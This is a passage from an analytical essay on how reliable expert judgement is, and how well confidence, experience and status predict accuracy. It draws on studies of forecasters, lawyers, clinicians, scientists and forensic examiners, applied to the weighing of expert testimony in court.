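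Klein is somewhat more hopeful than this advice suggests. The experts he studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes could put them in danger. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists also tend to refuse questions outside their field. A witness who does the same gives the judge or jury some reason to think he knows his limits, although he could still be overconfident about the questions he answers.

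Klein and Kahneman still disagreed about unusual problems when McKinsey Quarterly interviewed them about business decisions. Klein thought major strategic choices had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman trusted intuition less when a problem was unique or nearly so. The disagreement matters in court, where an expert who has handled thousands of routine cases may be testifying about an unusual one.

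### Shanteau's list of tasks

By the early 1990s, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how competent experts are. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought this was because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly chose experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Researchers who studied thinking mostly chose experts in fields such as physics, where the problems don't change while someone is working on them, and found their performance impressive.

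Shanteau compared the tasks in the two groups. These are the main contrasts he drew:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| the same task comes up repeatedly | each task is unique |
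| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they have to judge it as a whole |

He found real expertise in groups such as livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers, accountants and chess masters. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, intelligence analysts and court judges performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

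Many courtroom experts would fall on both sides of the table. A fire investigator, for example, examines debris that is physical and stays put, and a laboratory can analyse samples of it. But the investigator rarely gets dependable feedback, and each scene may be different. Shanteau's contrasts can show where to be suspicious but cannot establish how often such an investigator is right.

The two conditions are also easy to use circularly. If experts' failure is the only evidence that an environment is unpredictable, its unpredictability can't explain that failure. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss political forecasting. They say that nobody could have been sure beforehand how well the experts would do, and they treat the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the task is impossible. They also argue separately that small accidents can change history. If the fertilised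 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. Even so, records of performance are better evidence than an argument about what should be predictable.

### Wealth advisers

Kahneman obtained one such record when a firm that managed money for very rich clients invited him to give a talk. The firm gave him eight years of annual investment results for about 25 anonymous advisers. It based the advisers' bonuses mainly on these results. Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and calculated how closely the rankings agreed for each of the 28 pairs of years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to rank near the top each year.

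The 28 correlations averaged .01, almost exactly what luck would produce. With 25 advisers, luck alone would produce an average between about −.08 and .08 in 95% of cases. The record is therefore consistent with small differences in skill, but not with the large ones that the bonuses implied. The firm's executives had expected a low correlation, but none had expected zero.

This test compares the advisers only with each other. If all 25 had been equally brilliant, their rankings would have been just as random. To show that professional investors lack skill, Kahneman relies on other research, including the finding that at least two out of three mutual funds do worse than the market in any given year. But the comparison among colleagues is the relevant one for a fact-finder choosing between two experts. The adviser who ranked first last year would have had an impressive recent record and a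 large bonus, but neither would have been a reason to prefer his advice to that of the lowest-ranked adviser.

### Weather forecasters

Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 per cent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time, the same record as the imaginary investigator Adler. Weather forecasters do better, and their work meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

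A later study shows how detailed such a record can be. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website over 14 months, covering 42 places in the United States, from the same day to nine days ahead. They compared each stated chance of rain or snow with hourly measurements from a nearby weather station.

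The channel's same-day forecasts were reliable enough to take at face value when they gave a chance of rain between 40 and 90 per cent. Its low figures were much less reliable. The channel gave a 20 per cent chance 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5 per cent of those occasions. Bickel and Kim suspect that the software caused this. When forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", a program adjusted the probability to match, and it seems to have treated all chances below 30 per cent as much the same. Someone who knew the record could read "20 per cent" as about 5, just as a juror with Dunn's record could correct Dunn's figures.

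Bickel and Kim also compared the forecasts with a simple rule that always gives the average frequency of rain. They scored both by squared error, which penalises large misses much more than small ones. The channel's same-day forecasts had 36 per cent less error than the rule, but the advantage had almost disappeared at seven days, and at eight and nine days the forecasts were worse than the rule. Human forecasters rarely changed the computer's output beyond six days, and Bickel and Kim credit them with much of the better performance at shorter range. But tomorrow's weather is also easier to predict than next week's, so this comparison can't show how much the humans added.

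The difficulty of the task can matter more than who does it. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found that the accuracy of temperature and precipitation forecasts differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. The forecasters were highly accurate and largely agreed with each other, but they did only about as well as a simple statistical formula. Choosing the more distinguished of two of these forecasters would have made little difference to accuracy.

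### Political experts and fame

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' predictions over about two decades and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected 82,361 predictions from them. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose power, keep it or strengthen its position at the next election.

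On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. In a passage quoted by Marquette University Law School, Tetlock wrote that it made "virtually no difference" whether participants had doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information, or whether they had many years of experience or few.

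Tetlock found that more famous experts tended to be less accurate. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, he describes one view that well-known commentators must have good records, since editors would otherwise have dropped them. Another view is that the media care more about pleasing an audience than about accuracy, so fame might even go with being wrong. His results were closer to the second view. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary that experts were less accurate the more self-confident and famous they were and, beyond a certain point, the more they knew.

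Tetlock's explanation is that the media reward experts who sound confident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70 per cent chance of winning the presidency, while the most overconfident had given her 95 or 98 per cent. She lost, but it would take many such forecasts to show which group was better calibrated. Suppose two commentators always pick the same winners and are right 70 per cent of the time. One always gives his pick a 70 per cent chance, and the other always says 98 per cent. The second is the worse forecaster, with an average squared error of 0.29 against 0.21, though he will look better in the seven cases out of ten when their pick wins.

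Fame is only one part of an expert's status, distinct from a professorship or the respect of colleagues, so the inverse relation doesn't show that courts should trust obscure experts more. The finding about doctorates and experience is more relevant to the credentials that judges and jurors see. It suggests that a fact-finder may learn almost nothing from those credentials when the expert's task is close to impossible.

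### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Litigation is more predictable than world history, and lawyers find out how their cases end. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked American lawyers about a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving that or better. After the cases ended, 481 lawyers in 44 states reported the outcomes.

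The lawyers were 64 per cent confident on average, and 57 per cent of them met their goals. Their confidence was somewhat informative. Those who gave themselves a chance of 45 per cent or less had an average confidence of about 27 per cent, but about 48 per cent of them succeeded. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, 70 per cent of those who were 86 to 100 per cent confident succeeded. The university's announcement also says that surer lawyers were more likely to fall short of their goals, but by these figures the surest lawyers succeeded more often than the least sure. They still succeeded much less often than they expected.

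Random error in the lawyers' estimates could explain part of this pattern, as it did for the imaginary investigator Ellis, but it would not explain why the lawyers as a group were overconfident by 7 percentage points.

Experience made no visible difference. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were 63 per cent confident, and 55 per cent of them met their goal. Those with ten years or less were 65 per cent confident, and 57 per cent succeeded. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may take on harder cases, which could hide some real skill. The researchers also measured experience in years and did not ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled. That could matter, because an earlier study of Dutch criminal lawyers found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners, although years of practice alone did not help there either. A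 fact-finder might therefore learn more from how many similar cases an expert has handled than from how long the expert has practised.

One reason the lawyers had not learned from their results may be that they remembered their goals as lower than they had been, and so did not notice when their forecasts were wrong. Afterwards, 66 per cent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but judged by their original answers, only 57 per cent had. Of the 208 who had failed, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome.

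The researchers also tried to reduce the overconfidence by asking 212 of the lawyers, before they estimated their chances, to think of reasons why they might fail. Eighteen declined to give any. Koriat and colleagues had found in the laboratory that thinking of reasons against an answer made people more realistic, but here the lawyers asked for reasons were as confident on average as the others, at 64.3 per cent.

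Of the 859 lawyers who completed the first survey, 378 are missing from the results, mostly because their trials had been postponed. If postponed cases tend to go better or worse than the others, the true success rate could differ from 57 per cent.

### Specialists and practised generalists

Tetlock's results raise the question of whether generalists who are good at forecasting can predict as well as specialists. An earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found it unclear whether the generalists did better, partly because there was little data. A 2022 tournament has since provided more. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

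The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on questions in the specialists' fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them around the bottom 3 per cent of the tournament. Subject knowledge and forecasting skill each seem to make forecasts much more accurate than having neither.

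The two groups tied overall, but their accuracy differed by subject. On four tests of AI progress, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters only 9.7 per cent. On green technology, the specialists were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate only on AI. Someone who had seen only the AI questions would have concluded that specialists were better forecasters.

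Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is less damning than it sounds, because many questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened. When an event with a 5 per cent chance doesn't occur, a forecaster who sensibly gave it 5 per cent scores slightly worse than a rule that gives it zero. The rule would eventually score worse overall as some unlikely events occurred, but 38 questions may be too few for that to happen.

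Combining forecasts helped more than choosing one group over the other. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A jury that hears one expert from each side gets little of this benefit, especially when each party has chosen its own witness.

### Limits of these records

A high success rate can reflect easy questions. In the weather study, it rained during about 18 per cent of the same-day forecast periods, so someone who always predicted a dry day would have been right about 82 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the weather. Experts can often make their own questions easier. The lawyers chose their own minimum goals, and a lawyer who sets a low enough goal will nearly always reach it. Experts can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions, as they did in the forecasting tournament, or at least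 questions of similar difficulty.

Someone also has to decide what counts as being right, even for rain forecasts. Bickel and Kim counted a trace of precipitation as dry and used weather stations that were, on average, about five miles from the forecast location. Commentators' predictions leave far more room for argument, because "growing instability" can fit almost anything that follows. Tetlock avoided this by asking about outcomes he could check, such as whether economic growth fell within a stated range. Courtroom opinions are often too vague to score this way, as when an expert says the evidence is "consistent with" arson without saying how likely arson is.

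A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, so the scores were little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. Similarly, an expert witness's success in routine cases could be little help in judging their testimony in an unusual one.

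Most courtroom experts also judge the past rather than the future. A political forecaster can fail because the deciding events have not happened yet, but a fire already has a definite cause when the investigator arrives, and it may have left traces that a skilled person can read. Tetlock's results are therefore no reason to assume that fire investigators are guessing. But their opinions may never be tested, whereas anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. To find out how often investigators are right, researchers would have to start fires themselves and ask investigators who had not seen how each one began.

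## Tests with known answers: clinicians and scientists

Researchers can test doctors by describing a patient whose illness they already know, and scientists by asking for a quantity that someone has measured but not yet published. They then count the right answers. Everyone gets the same questions, so nobody can improve their score by choosing easy ones, as the trial lawyers could when they set their own goals.

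### A case file in four parts

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether clinicians judge a person better as they learn more about him. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes how 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a history of "adolescent maladjustment". The file came in four parts. The first introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked in a floral decorating studio. The others covered his childhood up to age 12, his years at school and college, and his army service and later life.

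After each part, the readers answered the same multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were based on facts about Kidd's life, which the readers had to infer from their general impression of his personality. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20 per cent right. The readers also gave the probability that each of their answers was right, from 20 per cent for a pure guess to 100 per cent for certainty.

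| Parts read | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 33% | 7 points |
| First two | 23% | 39% | 16 points |
| First three | 28% | 46% | 18 points |
| All four | 28% | 53% | 25 points |

After the first part, the readers did little better than guessing, and they more or less knew it. By the end, their confidence had risen by 20 percentage points but their accuracy by only 2, an increase that could easily be due to chance. By then, more than 90 per cent of them were overconfident.

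The questions were hard, and Gigerenzer's work suggests that selecting hard questions can by itself produce overconfidence. That might explain a gap between confidence and accuracy at any one stage, but not why the gap grew while the questions stayed the same. Kahneman's account fits better, because each new part of the file gave the readers more material for a story about Kidd, whether or not it helped them answer the questions. But the study covered only one patient, and perhaps nothing in the later parts of his file had any bearing on the answers. In that case no reader could have become more accurate, though a well-calibrated one would not have become more confident either.

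Expert witnesses often begin by listing everything they have read, but extra reading helps only if some of it bears on the question at hand. A fire investigator who has read every document in the case will probably feel surer than one who has seen only the debris, and jurors may find the long list reassuring, even if none of the documents bear on how the fire began. More information about a patient may not help either. In *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion* (2025), clinicians predicted which patients' broken bones would fail to heal, and some revised their predictions when they received more information after the operation. The revisions were as likely to make the predictions worse as better.

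### Are surer clinicians more accurate?

Oskamp's readers became more confident without becoming more accurate, but the most confident among them could still have been the most accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) examined whether confidence and accuracy were related across 36 studies from 1970 to 2011. In these studies, 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in judgements about mental health or personality, such as diagnoses and predictions of violence. Confidence and accuracy correlated at .15, with a confidence interval from .06 to .24. If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two randomly chosen clinicians will be the more accurate about 55% of the time, or between 52% and 58% across the confidence interval.

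Miller and colleagues take this as fairly good news. Almost all scholars had advised clinicians to temper their confidence, but Miller and colleagues conclude that it is "better calibrated with accuracy than previously assumed". However, a correlation cannot show whether confidence is too high overall. The correlation could still have been .15 if the clinicians in the 36 studies had all been far too sure, like Dunn. Their confidence can therefore carry a little information while the advice to temper it remains sound.

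The average also covers very different situations, since about half of the variation between the studies was due to real differences rather than chance. The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements. It was stronger when they worked from written materials, when the problem they were judging was common, and in older studies. Confidence may therefore be an especially poor guide to accuracy when a psychologist interviews a defendant and predicts a rare kind of violence. But Miller and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative correlations. This is the reverse of the usual publication bias and suggests that the true average is a little above .15.

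Professional training doesn't seem to make confidence an unusually good guide to accuracy. Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, analysed 213 datasets covering 9,132 people, mostly from laboratory tasks such as judging which way a pattern tilts or recognising words from a list. People with higher average confidence also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of .22 (interval .18 to .27). This interval overlaps with the one for clinicians, so the two groups may not differ. The correlation was .35 for memory tasks and .13 for perception tasks.

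These figures probably overstate how well confidence indicates accuracy in court. Jin and colleagues averaged each person's answers over about 500 trials, which removes most of the effect of luck, whereas jurors hear one opinion from each expert. They also found a much lower correlation when people rated their confidence on a continuous scale (.08) than when they chose from a fixed number of steps (.26). People may use a fine scale differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If so, a juror should not read much into the difference between one expert's "95 per cent" and another's "90".

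### Diagnosing physical illness

In an early study from 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that physicians greatly overestimated the chance that their patients had pneumonia. The result was discouraging because doctors who diagnose physical illness might be expected to be better at knowing when they are right than clinicians who treat mental illness, who often get poor feedback.

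Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025), in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies of doctors, nurses and medical students. Only 33 analysed calibration. Some of these found overconfidence and others underconfidence, and confidence often did not match accuracy, whatever the clinicians' experience. Aiyer and colleagues mapped the research without grading the quality of the studies, so we can't tell from their review how large the typical error is. Most of the studies used written cases, and in one experiment nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

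Experience did not always improve calibration overall, but experienced clinicians appeared better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence to suit. Clinicians who don't do this are about as sure on difficult cases as on easy ones, though less accurate. Experience may therefore give a doctor's confidence some of the resolution that Brandt's lacked. If so, an experienced witness's hesitation deserves to be taken seriously. The benefit shrinks if the jurors can already see that the case is complex, as it did with Castro and the photographs of the fire scene.

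Aiyer and colleagues also conclude that confidence and accuracy have partly different sources. Accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient details with no diagnostic value, much as Oskamp's readers had. If the professor's thirty years of practice are what made him certain, a juror who trusts him for his experience and then trusts him more because he sounds certain may be counting the same thing twice.

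The evidence on this point is mixed. Among medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of medical knowledge. Other studies found that experienced clinicians were less likely to interpret neutral information as support for their diagnosis. In one, they were no more accurate than others at first, but they were more willing to ask for more information and change their minds.

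Experience did little to protect clinicians from misleading early information. Clinicians of all kinds found early suggestions about a diagnosis hard to ignore, and considered fewer alternatives after receiving one. When researchers gave them a false patient history, both novices and experienced clinicians moved towards the wrong diagnosis and stayed fairly confident. Expert witnesses are open to the same problem because they often first hear about a case from the lawyer who hired them. Asking clinicians to consider alternatives improved their accuracy and calibration in one experiment, but simply telling them to reflect on their decision did not seem to help.

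### What years of practice add

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that their accuracy improves only slightly with training or experience. Researchers had generally concluded that it does not improve at all. The more experienced clinicians were ahead by a *d* of .12, where *d* is the gap between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A follow-up analysis of studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, put the advantage at .16, with an interval from .05 to .26.

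A fact-finder has to choose between two people, so *d* is more useful when expressed as the chance that the more experienced one does better. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the difference between one clinician's score and another's has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Dividing .16 by √2 gives .113, and about 54.5 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the more experienced clinician would do better 54 or 55 times in 100. The interval runs from 51 to 57, and the earlier estimate of .12 gives 53.

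Spengler and colleagues describe their result, a *d* of .12, as almost a 13 per cent increase in accuracy. If less experienced clinicians got 60 answers right out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, that *d* would put experienced clinicians at an average of 61.2. The difference is 1.2 right answers in every 100, though a reader could easily take "13 per cent" to mean 13 more.

Individual studies often find no benefit from experience. The study of broken bones found no significant correlation between clinicians' years of practice and their accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) covers 17 studies that compared how well different clinicians predicted how long dying patients would live. Several found no difference between the groups. Among radiation oncologists, for example, who tended to be too optimistic, years of experience made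 no difference. These results don't contradict the meta-analyses, because a study would need about 600 clinicians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of .16.

Experts who become more accurate may remain just as overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes research in which experts' estimates were closer to the truth than novices', but the ranges they gave were also narrower. Suppose two investigators estimate when fires started, and each gives ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the truth. The novice's errors have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and he gives ranges of 36 minutes either side of his estimates. The experienced investigator's errors have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and she gives ranges of 18 minutes either side. Each investigator's ranges contain the truth only about 45 per cent of the time. A fact-finder should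 prefer the experienced investigator's estimate, but should widen both ranges by the same proportion.

### Reputation among colleagues

Professionals usually know who is eminent in their field, and they could be better judges of skill than jurors. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health. They ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

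The participants first told each other briefly about their training, experience and current role. Each then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew from unpublished experiments, regulatory databases and similar sources. After seeing and discussing each other's estimates, the participants answered again in private.

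Experts and their colleagues agreed closely about who should do well, with self-ratings and colleagues' average ratings correlating at .85 across all the workshops. Agreement was high even in groups where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for only about a minute. They seem to have relied on the same signs, since colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience in every workshop. When colleagues agree that an expert is outstanding, their opinions may therefore be redundant, like Kahneman and Tversky's aptitude tests, and add little to what a juror can learn from the expert's CV.

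The ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the truth, so a negative correlation in their results means that people with higher status did better. The table below reverses the signs, so a positive correlation means that they did better.

| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
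| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | +.39 | −.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | −.22 | +.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −.19 | +.47 |
| Public health | 25 | +.36 | +.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | +.31 | +.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | +.37 | +.33 |

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, and none of the twelve correlations is statistically significant. But in nine of them higher status goes with better performance, although one of the nine is practically zero, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, and with 13, about .55.

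Combining the workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a positive correlation between status and accuracy of about .19 before discussion and .18 after it. Both 95 per cent intervals run from about zero to a little under .4. The best guess is that the more highly rated of two participants would be more accurate about 56 times in 100.

The short tests could also have hidden part of the relationship, because luck can easily change a score on five questions. For example, if the same people had taken a second, similar test and their scores on the two tests had correlated at only .4, luck alone would have reduced a true correlation of .30 to the observed .19.

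The workshop on frogs suggests one way experience can help. People with higher status did slightly worse than the rest before the discussion and better afterwards, because several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal once they had clarified the questions and heard other opinions. (Burgman and colleagues describe the result before discussion as favouring status, but by the definition they give with their figures it went the other way.) An expert witness who has worked alone, or only with one side's lawyers, may have missed the kind of discussion that helped these people.

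Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. A group's averaged final answers were usually about as good as those of its most highly regarded member, or better. In the risk analysis workshop, however, the most highly regarded person came second and slightly outperformed the group average.

A person can know a subject thoroughly and still make poor estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) distinguish knowledge of a subject from the ability to adapt it to new circumstances and from the ability to express it, and its limits, in numbers. Degrees and publications are mainly evidence of knowledge, but a witness who estimates the probability that a fire was deliberate also needs both abilities.

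### Scientists predicting replications

Researchers can also test scientists' judgement by asking them to predict the outcome of a replication, which repeats a published experiment to see whether the result appears again. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts from 138 experts and 58 trainees about replications of cancer experiments on mice. On average, the forecasters gave a 75 per cent chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five replications with published results did.

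The experts' forecasts, which also covered the size of the effects, had an average squared error of 0.40. Saying "50 per cent" every time would have given an error of 0.25. More confident experts did worse. Experts did slightly better if they had a higher h-index, a measure of status based on how many papers a scientist has published and how often others cite them. Experts tended to do worse on studies close to their own research, because they were more optimistic about those studies.

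These results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because every replication failed and the most pessimistic forecaster was therefore bound to score best. Someone who knew no biology and gave each one a 10 per cent chance of success would have had an average squared error of just 0.01. The eminent scientists may have been better at spotting weak experiments, or they may just have been more pessimistic. If all five replications had succeeded, the specialists would have scored better because they were more optimistic.

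Larger sets of replications with mixed outcomes make a fairer test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims, of which 151 succeeded, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The work is part of SCORE, a large research programme that also asked people to predict replication outcomes. Jones (2026), a science journalist who covered the results, writes that they were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time at best. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* also describes people's forecasts as reasonably accurate. These forecasts came from structured groups and prediction markets, so they don't show how far to trust one scientist's opinion.

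Individual scores are also available for *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, estimated the chance that each of 25 claims would replicate. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the claims. Before discussion, the best participant had an average squared error of 0.13 and the worst had 0.25, no better than answering "50 per cent" every time.

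Participants who scored higher on a 22-question quiz about statistics and research methods, taken before the workshop, made more accurate final estimates, with a correlation of .46. Because the group was small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .08 to .72, and each extra correct answer reduced the average squared error by only about 0.006. Even so, the quiz tested what people knew about the task, which years of practice and a list of publications show only indirectly.

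Summarising earlier evidence, Wintle and colleagues also write that more confident people are no more accurate on average, but that a person's confidence in a particular judgement may contain useful information. That would make confidence more useful for comparing one expert's opinions with each other than for choosing between experts, which is what jurors have to do.

Economists' forecasts show a slightly different pattern. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a task under 15 arrangements, only some of which used money to motivate them. Experts who were more confident or put in more effort were somewhat more accurate. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar research made no difference. The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual ones.

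### Comparing people who are all qualified

DellaVigna and Pope also compared the experts with students and members of an online sample. The experts as a group forecast the results more accurately, though they were no better at ranking the 15 arrangements. Range restriction can explain why being an expert helped while being a more eminent expert did not. When a study includes only people who already have a great deal of some quality, the remaining differences between them are small, so the quality seems to matter less than it does in the whole population.

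Suppose that training in fire investigation correlates .6 with accuracy across all adults, from people who have never seen a fire scene to veteran investigators. Courts hear only from people with plenty of training, and suppose that the standard deviation of training among them is a quarter of what it is among all adults. If each extra unit of training is equally valuable and everything else that affects accuracy varies as much as before, the correlation among witnesses is

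*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation among all adults and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With *r* at .6 and *u* at .25, the result is about .18. The better-trained of two randomly chosen adults would be the more accurate about 70 times in 100, but the better-trained of two witnesses only about 56 times. A weak correlation among experts, like the one in Burgman's workshops, is therefore compatible with training that matters a great deal.

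The first stages of training may also matter most. Lambert and Wertheimer, in a study included in Spengler's meta-analysis, compared people with no clinical experience with people who had a lot. The *d* was 1.71, meaning that an experienced person would do better than an inexperienced one about 89 times in 100. This was among the largest effects in the meta-analysis, so it shows the benefit of training in a favourable case, not a typical one.

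Range restriction cannot explain every poor result for experts. Oskamp's study included undergraduates, who did not differ significantly from the clinical psychologists, though with only six undergraduates and eight psychologists it could have missed a real difference. The trainees who forecast the cancer replications did about as well overall as the experts. Even much more training may not help when nobody can work out the answers or when a whole field shares the same mistaken optimism.

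Range restriction also doesn't make credentials a better way to choose between two qualified witnesses. The correlation of .6 in the example would help someone decide whether to believe a fire investigator or a passer-by, but the jurors in the arson trial have to choose between two investigators, so the correlation of .18 applies. It could be even lower for them, because two witnesses whom a judge has accepted probably differ less in training than the people at Burgman's workshops, some of whom had no relevant experience.

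The way lawyers choose witnesses could weaken the link further. The prosecution might have picked the professor for his title. The defence might have picked an investigator with only six years of practice because colleagues had seen her do exceptionally careful work. If lawyers tend to call people who have either impressive credentials or obvious skill, witnesses with modest credentials will often be skilful. Credentials and accuracy could then be unrelated or inversely related among witnesses, although they go together in the profession as a whole.

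## Blind tests of forensic examiners

Forensic examiners who compare fingerprints or bullets answer questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a suspect's finger left a mark. But like fire investigators, they seldom learn whether they were right. Verdicts are a poor guide because, as Martire and Edmond point out, they depend on much besides the examiner's opinion. A jury may correctly convict a burglar because of stolen goods in his car, even though the examiner matched him to somebody else's fingerprint. Examiners also tend to train on simplified examples and then testify about messier ones. Most of them therefore work in what Hogarth called a wicked environment.

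Examiners' beliefs about error vary widely, as one would expect given how little feedback they get. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners how often false positives occur, meaning how often an examiner declares that two samples have the same source when they don't. Some examiners said a false positive was impossible, while others thought it happened half the time in work such as fingerprint comparison. When asked where their estimate came from, 79 per cent could not name a source.

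Testers can make the samples themselves so that they know the correct answers. The examiner is not told the answers but usually knows that the samples are a test. In a fully blind test, the samples are disguised as an ordinary case.

### Proficiency tests

A proficiency test checks the work of a particular examiner or laboratory. Accredited American crime laboratories must take one every year in each discipline they practise. Many buy theirs from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), which sends them marks like those found at crime scenes, along with fingerprints from known people, and asks who left each mark. There is no time limit, and nobody stops examiners from conferring.

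*The Proficiency of Experts* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2018) collected the results of 39 of the company's fingerprint tests from 1995 to 2016. Some of the older reports were available only because another researcher, Simon Cole, had obtained them by subpoena. On average, 7 per cent of test-takers made at least one false positive and 7 per cent made at least one false negative. In 1995, 34 of 156 test-takers made a false positive, and in 2006, 78 of 333 did. In several other years only about 1 per cent did, and in one test of 31 people nobody did.

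These figures are percentages of people, not of fingerprint matches. If a test contains 12 marks and everyone has the same chance of a false positive on each, that chance must be about 0.6 per cent for 7 per cent of people to make at least one. Cole's analysis of the earlier tests gave a similar figure of 0.5 per cent, or 0.3 per cent without errors that might be clerical, though he doubted that naming the right finger of the wrong person should count as a clerical error.

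Even 0.6 per cent is well above the error rate examiners used to claim in court. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (2014) describes past claims that the method was infallible, or had a "zero error rate", as long as an experienced examiner applied it properly.

### Black-box studies

A black-box study estimates how accurate a whole discipline is. Researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose origin the researchers know, and score the conclusions without asking how the examiners reached them. The scores therefore reflect the combined effect of training, experience, equipment and method.

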